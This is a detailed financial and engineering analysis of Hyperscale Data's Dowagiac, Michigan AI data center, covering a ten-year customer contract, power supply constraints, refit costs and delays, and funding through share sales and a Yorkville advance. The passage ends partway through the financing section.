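Until Hyperscale Data discloses a guarantee, it is safer to assume the contract doesn't include one. The company may have left a guarantee out of its summary, but a well-known guarantor would be one of the deal's best selling points, and the company has promoted the deal repeatedly since June.

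### What the customer has to buy

The customer also has to fill the building with computers, which will probably cost far more each year than ACS's fee. HIVE's contract uses Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack that holds 72 AI chips. We assume that each rack draws about 140 kilowatts and costs about $4 million, though large buyers may pay less.

- 20,000 kilowatts ÷ 140 kilowatts = 142 racks
- 142 racks × 72 chips = 10,224 chips
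- 142 racks × $4 million = $568 million

At $3 million a rack, the total would still be $426 million. Newer racks may draw more power, so fewer would fit, but each would probably cost more. The first set of computers could therefore cost the customer nearly as much as ten years of payments to ACS.

At the price HIVE's customer pays, 142 full racks would bring in about $355 million a year. That customer pays $70 million a year for 2,016 chips in 28 racks, or $2.5 million per rack. This works out to about $35,000 per chip per year, close to the roughly $32,000 in QumulusAI's contracts.

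The customer would owe ACS $60 million a year. If it borrowed the whole $568 million at 10% and repaid it over five years, it would also owe lenders about $150 million a year. Together, these payments would be $210 million a year, or 59% of the customer's potential revenue, before staff, networking and any electricity that ACS bills separately. That leaves a comfortable margin if the customer's chips are busy and rental prices don't fall. If prices fell by half, the customer would lose money even with every chip in use.

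The ACS fee is only about 17% of the potential revenue, so the Dowagiac customer should be able to afford it at first. The later years are riskier because the customer owes ACS for ten years, while HIVE's contract lasts five and QumulusAI's contracts last three. If the customer starts in December 2026 with three-year contracts, it will need new buyers in December 2029, when its chips will be three years old.

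### How neoclouds borrow

Few neoclouds have half a billion dollars in cash, so most borrow against their chips and customer contracts. CoreWeave was marketing a $4.3 billion loan of this kind in late November, according to Voltgrid News' *CoreWeave Reportedly Markets $4.3B GPU Loan Tied to Meta Contract* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

CoreWeave gets a customer's commitment before it borrows. Meta agreed in 2025 to pay it up to about $14.2 billion through 2031, and in April 2026 the two companies announced another agreement for about $21 billion through 2032. CoreWeave borrows through a separate company, which pledges the chips as collateral. In many of these loans, lenders commit the full amount at the start and CoreWeave draws it as it buys equipment.

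The structure lets lenders rely more on the customer's credit than on CoreWeave's. The new loan is expected to get an investment-grade rating, even though all three major agencies rate CoreWeave's own debt as junk, which means they see a substantial risk of default. Some CoreWeave bonds recently traded at less than 75 cents on the dollar.

Even so, borrowing seems to be getting more expensive. The proposed interest rate is 3.25 percentage points above a benchmark, compared with 2.25 points on a similar loan in March, though the two loans differ in size and collateral. A smaller neocloud without a customer like Meta would probably pay more, if it could borrow at all.

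If the June customer has pledged its chips as collateral for a loan, ACS can't count on seizing them to recover unpaid fees, even though they are in its building. The lender does have a good reason to keep ACS paid while the chips are earning money, since they earn nothing without power. If a subsidiary with few assets signed the June agreement, ACS may also have no claim on the rest of the customer's group.

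Who rents computing from the June customer may therefore matter as much as who the customer is. If a company with strong credit has committed to rent the Dowagiac chips for several years, the June customer should be able to borrow money and pay ACS during that period. Hyperscale Data has not announced any such commitment.

A loan to Hyperscale Data could provide outside evidence that the customer can pay. On 28 October, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it had hired Newmark, a commercial real estate firm, to arrange long-term debt for the Michigan data center. A careful lender would want to know the customer's name and examine its finances before lending against its payments. If such a lender agrees to a large loan at an ordinary interest rate, secured only by the data center and the June agreement, that will be better evidence of the customer's credit than anything Hyperscale Data has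 published.

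## Checking the power supply

The customer's monthly fee depends on how many kilowatts ACS delivers, so even a rich customer will pay little if the campus runs short of electricity. Hyperscale Data has published several power figures for Dowagiac, some for the computers alone and others for the whole site.

| Amount | What it measures | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 28–30 MW | The site's present supply | Available now |
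| 20 MW | Critical power for the June customer | Promised in a signed contract |
| 52 MW | Critical power if the customer takes another 32 MW | Possible only if ACS has the power to offer |
| 70 MW | Total power, first growth target | Planned for about March 2027 |
| 300–340 MW | Total power the company hopes for | Planned, with no final contract announced |

### Fitting 20 MW into the present supply

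By 2 September, Hyperscale Data had stopped mining Bitcoin at Dowagiac, which freed the site's electricity for AI. Whether 20 MW of computers will fit depends on the PUE, because the same supply has to cover cooling and electrical losses. The highest PUE the site can afford is its total supply divided by 20 MW:

- 28 MW ÷ 20 MW = 1.40
- 30 MW ÷ 20 MW = 1.50

The higher limit is probably the right one. *Hyperscale Data Buys 48.5 Acres to Expand Michigan Data Center Campus* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes the 28 MW as IT capacity, meaning power for the computers, while the company usually gives the site's power as about 30 MW. If both figures are right, the Bitcoin mine had a PUE of about 1.07, which is believable for a mine that cools its machines with little more than fans.

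AI computers need more cooling equipment than that, and data centers vary widely in how efficiently they cool. The Uptime Institute's 2024 survey of data center operators found an average PUE of 1.56, though it covers many older buildings. Google reports about 1.09 across its own sites. Applied Digital, whose lease was one of the price benchmarks above, is a closer comparison. It has projected a PUE of 1.18 for its liquid-cooled AI campus in North Dakota. ACS is converting an old factory, so 1.3 seems a reasonably cautious assumption for Dowagiac.

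| PUE | Total power for 20 MW | Total power for 52 MW |
|---|---|---|
| 1.18 (Applied Digital's projection) | 23.6 MW | 61.4 MW |
| 1.3 | 26.0 MW | 67.6 MW |
| 1.4 | 28.0 MW | 72.8 MW |
| 1.5 | 30.0 MW | 78.0 MW |
| 1.56 (industry average) | 31.2 MW | 81.1 MW |

The 20 MW should therefore fit if ACS builds modern cooling, but not if the new halls are only as efficient as the average data center.

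The margin is thinner than the table suggests, because PUE is normally a yearly average and the power connection has to handle the worst hour. Michigan's cold winters lower the average but don't help on a hot July afternoon, when a site with an annual PUE of 1.25 might reach 1.4. But computers rarely all draw their maximum power at once, which restores some of the margin.

The June customer also has to share the site. The small cloud provider that signed in 2025 could need up to about 1.25 MW, including cooling. ACS installed some Nvidia chips in March 2025 but did not disclose how many. The company also plans to use more than 100,000 square feet of the building for AI and robotics, including robot assembly and testing, according to DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data’s Michigan AI Data Center Doubles its Land Holdings*.

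At a PUE of 1.3, the June customer would leave about 4 MW of the 30 MW for everyone else, enough for roughly 3 MW of computers. Until new supply arrives, any further AI customer at Dowagiac will have to be small.

Watershed Voice reported that in May the company planned to use the existing supply for an initial 30 MW AI expansion. If that figure meant total power, it matches 20 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.5, and the June agreement may take up the entire expansion.

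### Why 52 MW needs a new source

If the customer takes the extra 32 MW, its 52 MW of computers will need about 68 MW at a PUE of 1.3, more than twice the present supply. Better cooling can't make that supply sufficient, because the computers alone would need 52 MW.

Hyperscale Data says the 52 MW is about 17% of the 300 MW it hopes to have at the site. The arithmetic is right, but it compares critical power with total power. With cooling and losses included, at a PUE of 1.3, the customer would use about 23% of the 300 MW. The larger problem is that the 300 MW doesn't exist yet. The site has 30 MW now, and the customer would need about 225% of that.

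In July 2025, Hyperscale Data planned to grow from 30 MW to 70 MW within 20 months, and later to 340 MW, according to DBusiness' *Hyperscale Data Planning Major Expansion of Michigan AI Data Center by 2029* (2025). Oladimeji reported that the 340 MW includes 40 MW from natural gas "behind the meter", meaning it is generated on site rather than drawn from the grid. The remaining 300 MW matches the grid upgrade the company announced in February 2025.

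The increase from 30 MW to 70 MW is also exactly 40 MW, so it probably comes from the gas project. With 70 MW, the site could run 52 MW of computers at a PUE of up to 1.35. The company may well have chosen 32 MW for the right of first offer because that is about what the gas project could support. If so, the $3.0 billion estimate depends mainly on gas generators, and the much larger grid upgrade matters only for later customers.

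### The grid upgrade

Hyperscale Data (2025) announced on 19 February 2025 that ACS had reached an agreement in principle with "the local utility" to raise the site's power from about 30 MW to 300 MW. An agreement in principle usually means two parties accept the outline of a deal but are not yet bound by it. ACS and the utility were still negotiating a letter of authorization, the formal document that would start the work. The upgrade would then take 44 months.

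The company did not name the utility. Government Technology's *Small-Town Mayor Presses AI Company for Data Center Clarity*, which carries an April 2026 report from a Michigan news group, names Indiana Michigan Power as the site's supplier. That utility is a subsidiary of American Electric Power, one of the largest US electricity companies.

On 1 April 2026, almost 14 months after the company's announcement, Indiana Michigan Power told the reporter that it had no "agreements or commitments" to provide the amount of power in question. The announcement and the utility's answer can both be true, since an agreement in principle doesn't have to commit the utility to anything. But the utility's answer is the best outside evidence about the upgrade, and it shows that ACS had no contract for the additional power in April.

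Hyperscale Data promised in 2025 to report the main terms of the letter of authorization to the SEC in a Form 8-K. It does not appear to have done so. Because the 44 months start only when ACS and the utility sign, each month without a signature pushes the upgrade back by a month:

- A signature in February 2025 would have meant completion in October 2028.
- In mid-2025 the company was aiming for the third quarter of 2029, according to Inspenet's *Hyperscale Data to complete its 340 MW AI data center campus*. To meet that date, ACS would have had to sign by January 2026 at the latest.
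- A signature in January 2027 would mean completion in September 2030.

For the full upgrade to be ready by 23 June 2028, the deadline on which the $3.0 billion estimate depends, ACS would have had to sign the letter in October 2024, four months before it announced the agreement in principle. ACS could offer the capacity before it is ready, but the customer would then be ordering power that might not arrive until 2030.

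A partial upgrade might come sooner. The company said in the 2025 announcement that it expected to discuss ways for the utility to supply some additional power while the main work was under way. It has not reported any result from those discussions.

### Why the utility might wait

A utility that builds lines and substations for a data center has to recover the cost over many years. If the data center closes early, the utility's other customers may have to pay the rest. Regulators have therefore started to require long-term commitments from large new users.

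Indiana regulators approved such rules for Indiana Michigan Power in February 2025. Sailo (2025) reported that large new customers, including data centers, must make long-term financial commitments so that the cost of serving them doesn't fall on existing customers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google were parties to the settlement behind the rules. The Indiana order doesn't apply in Michigan, but it is a good guide to what the same utility is likely to want from ACS.

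Such a commitment would be very large for a company of this size. At the 8 cents per kilowatt-hour assumed earlier, an additional 270 MW running all year would cost about $189 million:

- 270 MW × 8,760 hours = 2.37 million megawatt-hours
- 2.37 million megawatt-hours × $80 = $189 million

That is more than Hyperscale Data's entire revenue, about $179 million a year at the rate of its latest reported quarter, July to September 2026. Even if the company promised to pay for only half of the new power, it would owe about $95 million a year, whether or not it had found customers to use that power.

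ACS therefore needs customers before it can safely sign for the power, but large customers want to see the power before they sign. The June agreement helps only a little, because the present supply can serve it.

In December 2025, the state regulator, the Michigan Public Service Commission (MPSC), approved contracts between the utility DTE Electric and a data center, which show what a finished power contract looks like. *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025) gives their minimum length as 19 years. In an emergency that threatened the whole grid, DTE would also have to cut the data center's supply before that of its other customers.

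Both terms would matter at Dowagiac. If ACS had to sign for 19 years to serve a customer whose initial term is ten years, it could owe the utility for nine years after the customer left. If the utility could interrupt the supply, ACS might owe the customer service credits unless it had enough backup power. Interruptions are less of a problem for a Bitcoin mine, which loses income only while its machines are off. Anyone checking the June agreement should ask whether the existing 30 MW supply is firm or interruptible.

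### The gas project

ACS also has a design agreement with SEMCO Energy, a Michigan gas utility, covering gas to fuel about 40 MW of generation. A design agreement normally pays for engineers to work out what pipes and equipment a project needs and how much they would cost. It doesn't oblige the gas company to build them or supply the gas, and it doesn't provide any generators.

The design work is necessary because generating 40 MW would take a lot of gas for Dowagiac, a city of about 5,700 residents. Generators of ordinary efficiency, running all year, would burn about 3 million MMBtu (million British thermal units), roughly as much gas as 30,000 Michigan homes use in a year.

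After the design is finished, ACS would still need to sign a contract for the pipe and the gas, order the generators, and get an air-pollution permit from the state and any approvals the city requires. In April 2026 the mayor, Patrick Bakeman, wrote to Horne that the company had neither applied for nor received any of the approvals its expansion needed. Bakeman expected to see plans within 45 days. A few days before that deadline, the company had not disclosed any new permit applications.

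The 20-month schedule from July 2025 ends in about March 2027. In September 2026, Oladimeji still gave the site's capacity as 30 MW. As of early December, the company doesn't appear to have announced a final gas supply contract or an order for generators, so it looks very unlikely to meet the March 2027 target.

The June 2028 deadline is more realistic. Gas generators can take much less time to build than a major grid upgrade, but many data center developers now want them, so buyers may have to wait. If ACS signed the remaining contracts early in 2027, it could plausibly have 40 MW running by mid-2028. If it hasn't ordered generators by the end of 2027, it probably won't have any capacity ready for the customer to accept by the deadline.

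Forty megawatts of generators may also provide less than 40 MW of dependable power. If ACS installs four 10 MW generators and one is out of service, the site has 30 MW from the other three and 30 MW from the grid. At a PUE of 1.3, that 60 MW supports about 46 MW of computers, 6 MW less than the customer would expect. ACS could solve this with a fifth generator, at extra cost.

The contracts and targets for each source compare as follows:

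| Source | Power | Latest known agreement | When it could be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing grid connection | 28–30 MW | Utility already supplies the site | Now |
| Gas generators on site | About 40 MW | Design agreement with SEMCO Energy | Company target of about March 2027; mid-2028 is more plausible |
| Grid upgrade | About 270 MW more | Agreement in principle from February 2025 | September 2030 if ACS signs in January 2027 |

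Only the existing connection rests on a supply arrangement that is already in operation.

### What the extra land adds

Hyperscale Data's purchase of 48.5 acres next to the campus is the easiest part of the expansion to confirm, since land sales leave a public record. When the company announced the deal on 30 March 2026, it didn't say where the land was. The city manager, Kevin Anderson, had no documents identifying the property, according to Watershed Voice's *Hyperscale Data announces planned land acquisition* (2026). The company completed the purchase in June without publishing the price.

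The land doesn't come with electricity, but it could make new supply easier to build by providing room for a substation, generators or a gas line. In its 2025 announcement, Hyperscale Data listed failure to obtain land rights and rights-of-way among the risks that could end the grid upgrade. Owning the neighboring woodland may remove part of that risk, but a new power line would probably have to cross other people's land too.

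Lack of space does not seem to have held the project back. The campus covered about 34 acres when the company set out its 340 MW plan in July 2025, and the plan didn't depend on buying more. Ault, like Horne, has since described the new land as a buffer. If the company keeps the trees for that purpose, it can't use the same ground for substations and generators.

Studies and preliminary agreements are better evidence than land, because they involve the companies that would have to supply the energy. An engineering study can show whether a connection is technically possible and roughly what it would cost. If the study shows that the project is too expensive, the company may quietly drop it. In May 2026, Hyperscale Data cautioned that the larger expansion might never be approved, financed or economically viable.

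The company was already advertising 300 MW at the site in 2021, which is another reason for caution. A buyer considering the $750 million minimum price for the data center should pay very little for the other 270 MW until Indiana Michigan Power confirms that ACS has signed for it.

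## Converting the building and meeting the dates

The Dowagiac campus probably has enough electricity for the customer's first 20 MW of computers, but a hall built for Bitcoin miners can't deliver it in the form AI computers need, so ACS has to rebuild part of the old factory. The contract's target date for the first 10 MW was 21 September 2026. As of 5 December, Hyperscale Data does not appear to have announced that any of the new capacity is in service.

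### From a mining hall to an AI hall

A Bitcoin mine is about the simplest kind of data center: rows of shoebox-sized machines, each drawing 3 or 4 kilowatts, with fans blowing air through them. At 3.5 kilowatts each, 28 MW would run 8,000 machines. Removing them is quicker than the rest of the conversion. ACS switched off its miners on 1 September, and Hyperscale Data expects to sell them at a gain.

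The electrical work takes longer. Power reaches a site at high voltage and must pass through transformers and switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) before it can run a computer. An AI rack of the kind assumed earlier draws about 140 kilowatts, as much as 40 mining machines, and takes up less than a square meter of floor. The mine's cables are therefore likely to be the wrong size and in the wrong places. AI halls also commonly have two separate supply paths to each rack, so technicians can repair one while the computers run on the other.

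Transformers and switchgear can take a year or more to arrive, so whether a schedule is realistic depends heavily on when they were ordered. The company reported that it had prepaid for equipment by May 2026, before it had a signed customer. Its dates were ambitious but possible if that equipment included the items that take longest to arrive, and probably never realistic otherwise.

Many Bitcoin mines have no backup power. An AI hall normally has an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries that powers the computers for a few minutes while generators start. Manufacturers now sell much of this equipment in factory-built blocks, which reduces the wiring work on site. Baxtel's *Hyperscale Data*, a directory page about the campus, includes news of one such product, a 2.5 MW module that Schneider Electric launched in September. Four modules would support a 10 MW phase, with no spare.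 ACS does not appear to have disclosed whose equipment it is installing.

Almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling system has to remove about 20 MW of it. Air can cool the 40-kilowatt racks in ACS's 2025 agreement. At 140 kilowatts, the usual method is to pump liquid through metal plates attached to the chips and release the heat outdoors. A closed-loop system reuses the same liquid. Oracle plans one for a much larger campus in Saline Township, Michigan, and expects it to use about as much water in a year as an office building, according to Converge Digest's *Oracle confirms AI data center buildout in Michigan*. The outdoor fans can be noisy, which matters at a site so close to homes.

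A Bitcoin mine sends and receives very little data and can run on an ordinary internet connection. A neocloud has to move enormous files and serve its own customers, so it will probably want fiber-optic lines from at least two directions in case a digger cuts one. The neocloud usually connects its own chips to each other inside the hall.

The next step is testing, known as commissioning. Engineers check each pump, breaker and generator separately before testing everything together. They bring in load banks, which are giant electric heaters, to draw as much power as the computers will. They then cut the grid supply to see whether the batteries and generators take over. This can take weeks, and any serious fault adds more. A careful customer would wait until the hall passes before accepting it and installing hundreds of millions of dollars of computers.

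The Dowagiac plan is unusual for its speed rather than for the work involved. Data Center Frontier describes a similar project in Kansas City as part of a growing trend. The neocloud Lambda is refitting an existing facility there as an AI center of more than 100 MW.

### Why AI customers need steadier power

Bitcoin mining is a series of independent guesses, so a five-minute power failure costs a mine only about five minutes of income.

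Training an AI model can take thousands of chips that work on a single calculation and constantly exchange results, so losing a few racks can stop all of them. The job then has to restart from its last saved copy, and the customer also loses the work done since then and the time it takes to restart.

The customer's first 20 MW could power about 10,000 chips. They would earn about $41,000 an hour at the $35,000 a year that HIVE's customer pays for each chip. A five-minute outage would waste about $3,400 if only those five minutes of work were lost, but more than $120,000 if it set the job back by three hours.

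In data center contracts, the operator often promises a minimum level of availability. A 99.9% standard allows the power to be off for almost nine hours a year, while 99.99% allows only 53 minutes, and meeting that limit usually takes more spare equipment. The company's summary of the June agreement doesn't give the standard, which makes the refit's cost harder to judge.

### What the refit should cost

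The company planned to refit about 60,000 square feet, roughly a tenth of the building, for $100 million to $120 million, or $5 million to $6 million per megawatt of critical power. Floor space shouldn't be a problem, since 142 racks would have more than 400 square feet each, most of it available for power and cooling equipment.

In June, Hyperscale Data also set a target of about $120 million for a reserve account to pay for work at the campus. The company lists construction, electrical distribution, cooling and networking equipment as uses, but doesn't mention AI computers. Because the account is for the whole campus, some of the money could go to work that this customer doesn't need.

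For comparison, the property firm JLL put the average cost of building a data center, excluding the tenant's computers, at $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025 and forecast $11.3 million for 2026.

The Saline Township campus offers a comparison within Michigan. Its developer, Related Digital (2026), puts the project at $16 billion, and OpenAI's *Expanding Stargate to Michigan* (2025) gives its size as more than one gigawatt (1,000 MW), so the cost is at most $16 million per megawatt. That is unlikely to include all the computers, because AI chips cost about $28 million per megawatt at the rack price assumed earlier.

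Figures that include chips are much higher. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised its estimates for Meta's data center in Aiken from 69 MW and $2.6 billion to 129 MW and $4.9 billion, about $38 million per megawatt in both cases. The cost rose with the number of chips, so it probably includes them. Subtracting $28 million per megawatt for chips leaves about $10 million for everything else, close to JLL's average.

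| Project | Cost per MW | What the cost probably covers |
|---|---|---|
| Dowagiac refit | $5–6 million | Power, cooling, networking and building work in an existing factory |
| Average data center (JLL) | $10.7 million in 2025 | The building and its power and cooling systems |
| Saline Township campus | Up to $16 million | A new campus, without most of the computers |
| Meta's Aiken data center | About $38 million | The data center and its AI chips |

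ACS has budgeted $5 million to $6 million per megawatt, about half the average for a data center. Some saving makes sense, because ACS already has a building, land and a grid connection. But power and cooling equipment usually makes up most of the cost, and ACS has to buy it in the same market as everyone else, so the budget looks low.

The customer's one-time fit-out payments may explain part of the difference, if the company's budget excludes the work those payments cover. ACS may also be reusing some of the mine's electrical equipment or installing less backup than a new data center would have. If the real cost were $9 million per megawatt, the refit would cost $180 million. The extra $60 million would equal a full year of the customer's fees at a constant price.

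### Promises and outcomes

| Promise | Due | Position on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepay for equipment | May 2026 | Done, according to the company |
| Complete the purchase of 48.5 acres | Late May | Done on 26 June, about four weeks late |
| Publish monthly progress reports | From July | One update found, from 17 September |
| Stop Bitcoin mining | Mid-October | Done on 1 September, according to the company |
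| Deliver the first 10 MW | 21 September | No announcement found |
| Start earning revenue from the customer | Late September at the earliest | No announcement found |
| Separate ACG from the group | Third quarter of 2026 | Not done; now expected in 2027 |
| Deliver the second 10 MW | 20 December | Not yet due |
| Reach full service | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Not yet due; no announcement found |

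The company has done best on the simpler promises. It finished the land purchase, which Hyperscale Data (2026) announced on 26 June, and it turned off the miners about six weeks before Horne's deadline. The Block's *Hyperscale Data shares hit all-time low as company flips Michigan site* (2026) also reported the shutdown, but relied on the company's release. According to The Block, the company still mines Bitcoin in Montana, so mining income in the group's accounts after September doesn't mean the Dowagiac miners are running again.

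The shutdown announcement is also the best evidence that the first phase was late. On 2 September, 19 days before that phase was due, Hyperscale Data cited "engineering design and equipment procurement" as examples of its progress. A project about to hand over 10 MW would normally be testing its equipment by then. Some of the work could have been further along than those examples suggest, but the company would have had good reason to say so.

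Later evidence suggests the same. On 10 November, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it had sold its remaining Bitcoin, partly to fund the Michigan data center, so it still had bills to pay there. In late November, the latest news on Baxtel's page about the campus was still that mining had ended, and the page showed no growth in the site's power since 2022.

Hyperscale Data (2026) published preliminary third-quarter revenue on 16 November, but those results can't establish whether ACS delivered the first 10 MW on time. Even with on-time delivery, ACS would have billed for only about ten days before the quarter ended. At $250 per kilowatt-month, that is roughly $0.8 million, less than 2% of the group's revenue.

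The lack of an announcement is more informative, because a company that publicized a seven-rack agreement would almost certainly have announced the first 10 MW of this one. The first phase is therefore very likely at least 11 weeks late, and the second is unlikely to be ready by 20 December. ACS could still deliver the first 10 MW by the end of the year. The company could then say that service had started in the fourth quarter, but it would be supplying half of what the customer ordered.

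The delay has had a modest direct cost so far. The ten contract years don't begin until late December, so delivery on 21 September would have given ACS about three extra months of fees on 10 MW. Those fees, which ACS can't make up later, would have been worth up to $7.5 million at a constant price.

A more serious risk is that the customer uses its right to terminate the agreement over unfinished work and recovers its $5 million signing charge. Missing a target date may not give it that right, because construction contracts often allow extra time for late deliveries or for changes the customer requests. If the two sides have since agreed to a major change in the dates, Hyperscale Data may have to report it to the SEC.

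### What the $70 million covers

On 17 September, Hyperscale Data (2026) announced that it had invested more than $70 million "in Alliance Cloud Services and the Michigan Facility". The figure probably includes spending from before the refit, so comparing it with the $120 million budget, which gives almost 60%, probably overstates how much of the refit has been paid for.

The headline gives no starting date, and it counts money put into ACS as well as into the building. The total could go back to 2020 and include the $12.3 million the group had put into the data center by May 2022. It could also include the buyout of ACS's other owners, the Nvidia servers installed in 2025 and the land bought in June.

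The timing also makes it unlikely that all $70 million went on this refit. ACS signed the agreement 86 days before the update, so spending that much in between would mean almost $6 million a week, mostly while the company was still mining Bitcoin in the building. Large equipment deposits could account for that much, and some of them came before the signing. Even so, the figure is more likely a lifetime total.

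Subtracting only the $12.3 million leaves about $58 million, or roughly half of the budget. The amount spent on the refit is probably lower, because the $58 million still includes four years of other spending. Spending also doesn't measure progress, since ACS could have paid for half of the equipment and have none of it working.

In June, the company promised to publish monthly reports giving the balance of the reserve account, the money spent from it each month, and the progress of construction. Five should have appeared by the end of November, but the September update seems to be the only one. Its headline figure is a cumulative total, so it doesn't show how much the company spent in any month.

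### Earlier plans for the building

Before the June agreement, the company already had a plan to turn the Dowagiac campus into an AI data center. By September 2025, it had begun to convert part of the site, according to TheFly's *Hyperscale Data to add capacity at Michigan Data Center for AI solutions*. It was ordering equipment, and initial construction was under way.

Hyperscale Data aimed to install servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips, then the newest generation. At the time, it had 16 servers with Nvidia chips running in a separate hall, and it planned to keep mining Bitcoin during the work (Hyperscale Data, 2025). If each server held eight chips, a common design, the site had 128 chips, and the June customer could install about 80 times as many.

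The company doesn't appear to have announced that the Blackwell servers went into service. A year after reporting that construction had begun, it was again describing design and procurement, this time for the June customer. ACS may have been able to reuse some of the earlier work, or it may have had to start again, since a hall designed for its own servers wouldn't necessarily suit a neocloud with 140-kilowatt racks.

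ACS did complete a smaller project. In September 2025, Hyperscale Data (2025) reported that ACS had installed its first Nvidia chips at the site and was expanding its work with a Silicon Valley cloud provider. The expansion suggests that ACS can host AI computers on a small scale, though the company was again the source. A small project also needs far less new power and cooling equipment than a large one.

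The company also planned an on-demand cloud service that would rent out AI chips (GPUs) for short periods, but it doesn't seem to have announced a launch. The prospective July 2026 agreement would have put the company in a similar business, but that deal has not appeared either.

A plan for a robotics hub with 500 jobs came out in April 2026. That is nearly three times as many jobs as Dowagiac lost when National Copper Products closed, and about one for every 11 residents. The hub doesn't seem to have opened or hired on a large scale so far. Eight months is too soon to call the plan a failure, but the 500 jobs shouldn't count as a benefit of the June agreement. A 20 MW data center usually needs only a few dozen permanent staff.

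This record is a reason to expect delays, though the June project, unlike the earlier ones, has a contract with penalties and a customer that has reportedly paid $10.6 million. ACS could delay its own server project without owing anyone an explanation, but it has to answer to this customer.

### What would count as delivery

The first thing to look for is commissioned megawatts, meaning capacity that has passed the full test with load banks. A photograph of a new transformer doesn't show this, and an announcement that a hall is "energized" may mean only that the power is connected. A useful announcement would give the megawatts tested and the date, and name the engineering firm that ran the test.

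Customer acceptance is stronger evidence, because the customer has a reason to refuse a hall that doesn't work. Accepting 10 MW probably also means the customer starts paying for it. A statement from the customer would be the best evidence, and would also reveal its name.

Billed revenue is the hardest evidence to fake. The fourth-quarter accounts, due by about the end of March 2027, should give the first real indication. A full quarter of fees for 10 MW would come to about $7.5 million at $250 per kilowatt-month, or $4.2 million at the $140 that the size of the deposit may suggest, so the first full quarter could also help show which price estimate is closer. Readers should leave out deposits and fit-out payments, which the customer can make before any computer is running. They should also check whether unpaid invoices are rising as fast as revenue, because the customer may not be paying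 its bills if they are.

Local permit and inspection records could provide evidence sooner. Work on this scale should need electrical and mechanical permits, and inspectors have to approve the result. Anyone can request these records from a local government under Michigan's Freedom of Information Act. A final electrical approval for the new halls would be stronger evidence than another progress report from the company.

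Online directories are less reliable. Data Center Map's *Hyperscale Data Michigan* lists a 40 MW natural gas expansion as operational since February 2025, but the latest known agreement for that project covers only its design. Press releases can also look like independent reporting. For example, the September announcement about the end of mining appeared on a website of the *Washington City Paper*, but the company wrote the text.

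A long-term loan could also be useful evidence. Skadden's *Hyperscaler Data Centers* (2025), a law firm guide, explains that permanent loans often replace construction debt once a data center is running and earning predictable rent. The construction risk has gone by then, so the owner can usually borrow more cheaply. If Newmark finds a lender for the Dowagiac campus before the halls are working, the loan's interest rate and conditions should give some idea of how likely the lender thinks ACS is to finish.

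## Checking how the work is financed

Hyperscale Data started the refit without all the money to finish it. In its accounts for July to September, the company put the total cost of the 20 MW project at $122.1 million, according to CoinLab's *Hyperscale warns of funding gap with $74.8M AI spending ahead* (2026). It had paid about $47.3 million by 31 October and expected to spend the other $74.8 million between November and March 2027. It also warned that its cash and available funding would not cover its needs for the next 12 months.

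The accounts also confirm that the "more than $70 million" the company reported in September covered more than the refit. By the end of October, six weeks later, the company had paid $47.3 million toward the refit, or 39% of its cost, so at least $23 million of the earlier figure went on something else.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Cash raised |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Company ends an earlier ATM offering | $24.7 million over the life of the offering |
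| 11 June | Advance from the investment fund Yorkville | $15.0 million |
| 18 June | New ATM offering | Limit of $300 million |
| By 29 June | Customer's signing charge and deposit | $10.6 million |
| Late July to 8 November | Sale of about 1,113 Bitcoin | $74.4 million |
| 12 October | Company cuts the ATM limit by $200 million | None |
| 28 October | Company hires Newmark to find a long-term loan | None announced |
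| 6 and 18 November | Two rounds of convertible financing | $15 million |
| 20 November | Exchange offer for existing shares | None; the company pays out cash |

### How an at-the-market offering works

In an **at-the-market (ATM) offering**, a listed company gradually sells new shares on the stock exchange at the current market price. Under the June agreement, Hyperscale Data sets the number of shares, the sales period and the minimum price, and a broker, Spartan Capital, sells them. Either side can suspend the sales. The $300 million was the most the company could sell, and nobody had promised to buy any of the shares.

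New shares reduce each existing holder's percentage of the company, which is called dilution. Whether the holder also loses money depends on the price at which the new shares are sold. Suppose a company is worth $20 million and has 100 million shares, so each is worth 20 cents. A holder with one million shares owns 1%, worth $200,000.

- If the company sells another 100 million shares at 20 cents, it has $20 million more in cash. The holder now owns 0.5% of a company worth $40 million, which is still $200,000.
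- If it has to sell them at 10 cents, it raises only $10 million. The holder owns 0.5% of a company worth $30 million, or $150,000.

In the second case, the buyers got $50,000 of this holder's money. A company that sells many shares quickly can also push the price down, so later sales raise less.

Hyperscale Data had already sold about 137.6 million shares through its previous ATM offering, which ended in May, raising $24.7 million at an average of 18 cents each (Hyperscale Data, 2026). It then offered to buy back up to 23.8 million shares at 21 cents, an offer that expired on 8 June (Hyperscale Data, 2026). Ten days later it launched the new ATM offering. Selling shares at 18 cents and buying them back at 21 loses money for the remaining holders unless the shares are worth more than 21 cents, in which case the company should not have sold them at 18.

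The company's plans for the new money also changed quickly. On 18 June, it said it intended to spend most of the money on its Michigan and Montana sites, more Bitcoin, and precious metals such as gold and silver, and that management would have broad discretion (Hyperscale Data, 2026). Eleven days later, it announced the Michigan reserve account and said it expected the ATM offering to provide most of the $120 million target.

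### Is the ATM cheap?

When Hyperscale Data announced the reserve account in June, it argued that all its other sources of capital were more expensive than the ATM and that some would add to its debt.

Debt is a risk for this project because loan payments begin immediately or soon after borrowing, while the new halls earn nothing until they work. Shares have no interest or repayment date, so the company can't default on them if the project is late. It can also stop selling shares when the price is low.

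The claim about cost is much weaker. People who buy new shares get a part of all future profits, including whatever the June agreement earns. An ATM offering therefore benefits existing holders if the shares sell for more than they are worth, but costs them money if the shares sell for less, even though no interest expense appears in the company's accounts.

Management seems to think the shares are undervalued. In September it believed that the Michigan data center alone could be worth $1.25 billion or more, many times the company's recent market value. If management is right, selling shares at the market price is about the most expensive way the company could pay for the refit.

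### The Yorkville advance

A week before the new ATM offering, Hyperscale Data borrowed from Yorkville on more complicated terms. According to the company's SEC filing, it received $15,000,520, or 94% of the $15,958,000 it owes. The debt carries interest of 4% a year, rising to 18% if the company defaults.

Yorkville can collect the debt in new shares instead of cash. It pays the lower of 21.53 cents a share and 90% of the lowest daily average price over the previous five trading days. If that lowest average was 20 cents, Yorkville would cancel 18 cents of debt for each share it received. The market-based price can't go below 10 cents.

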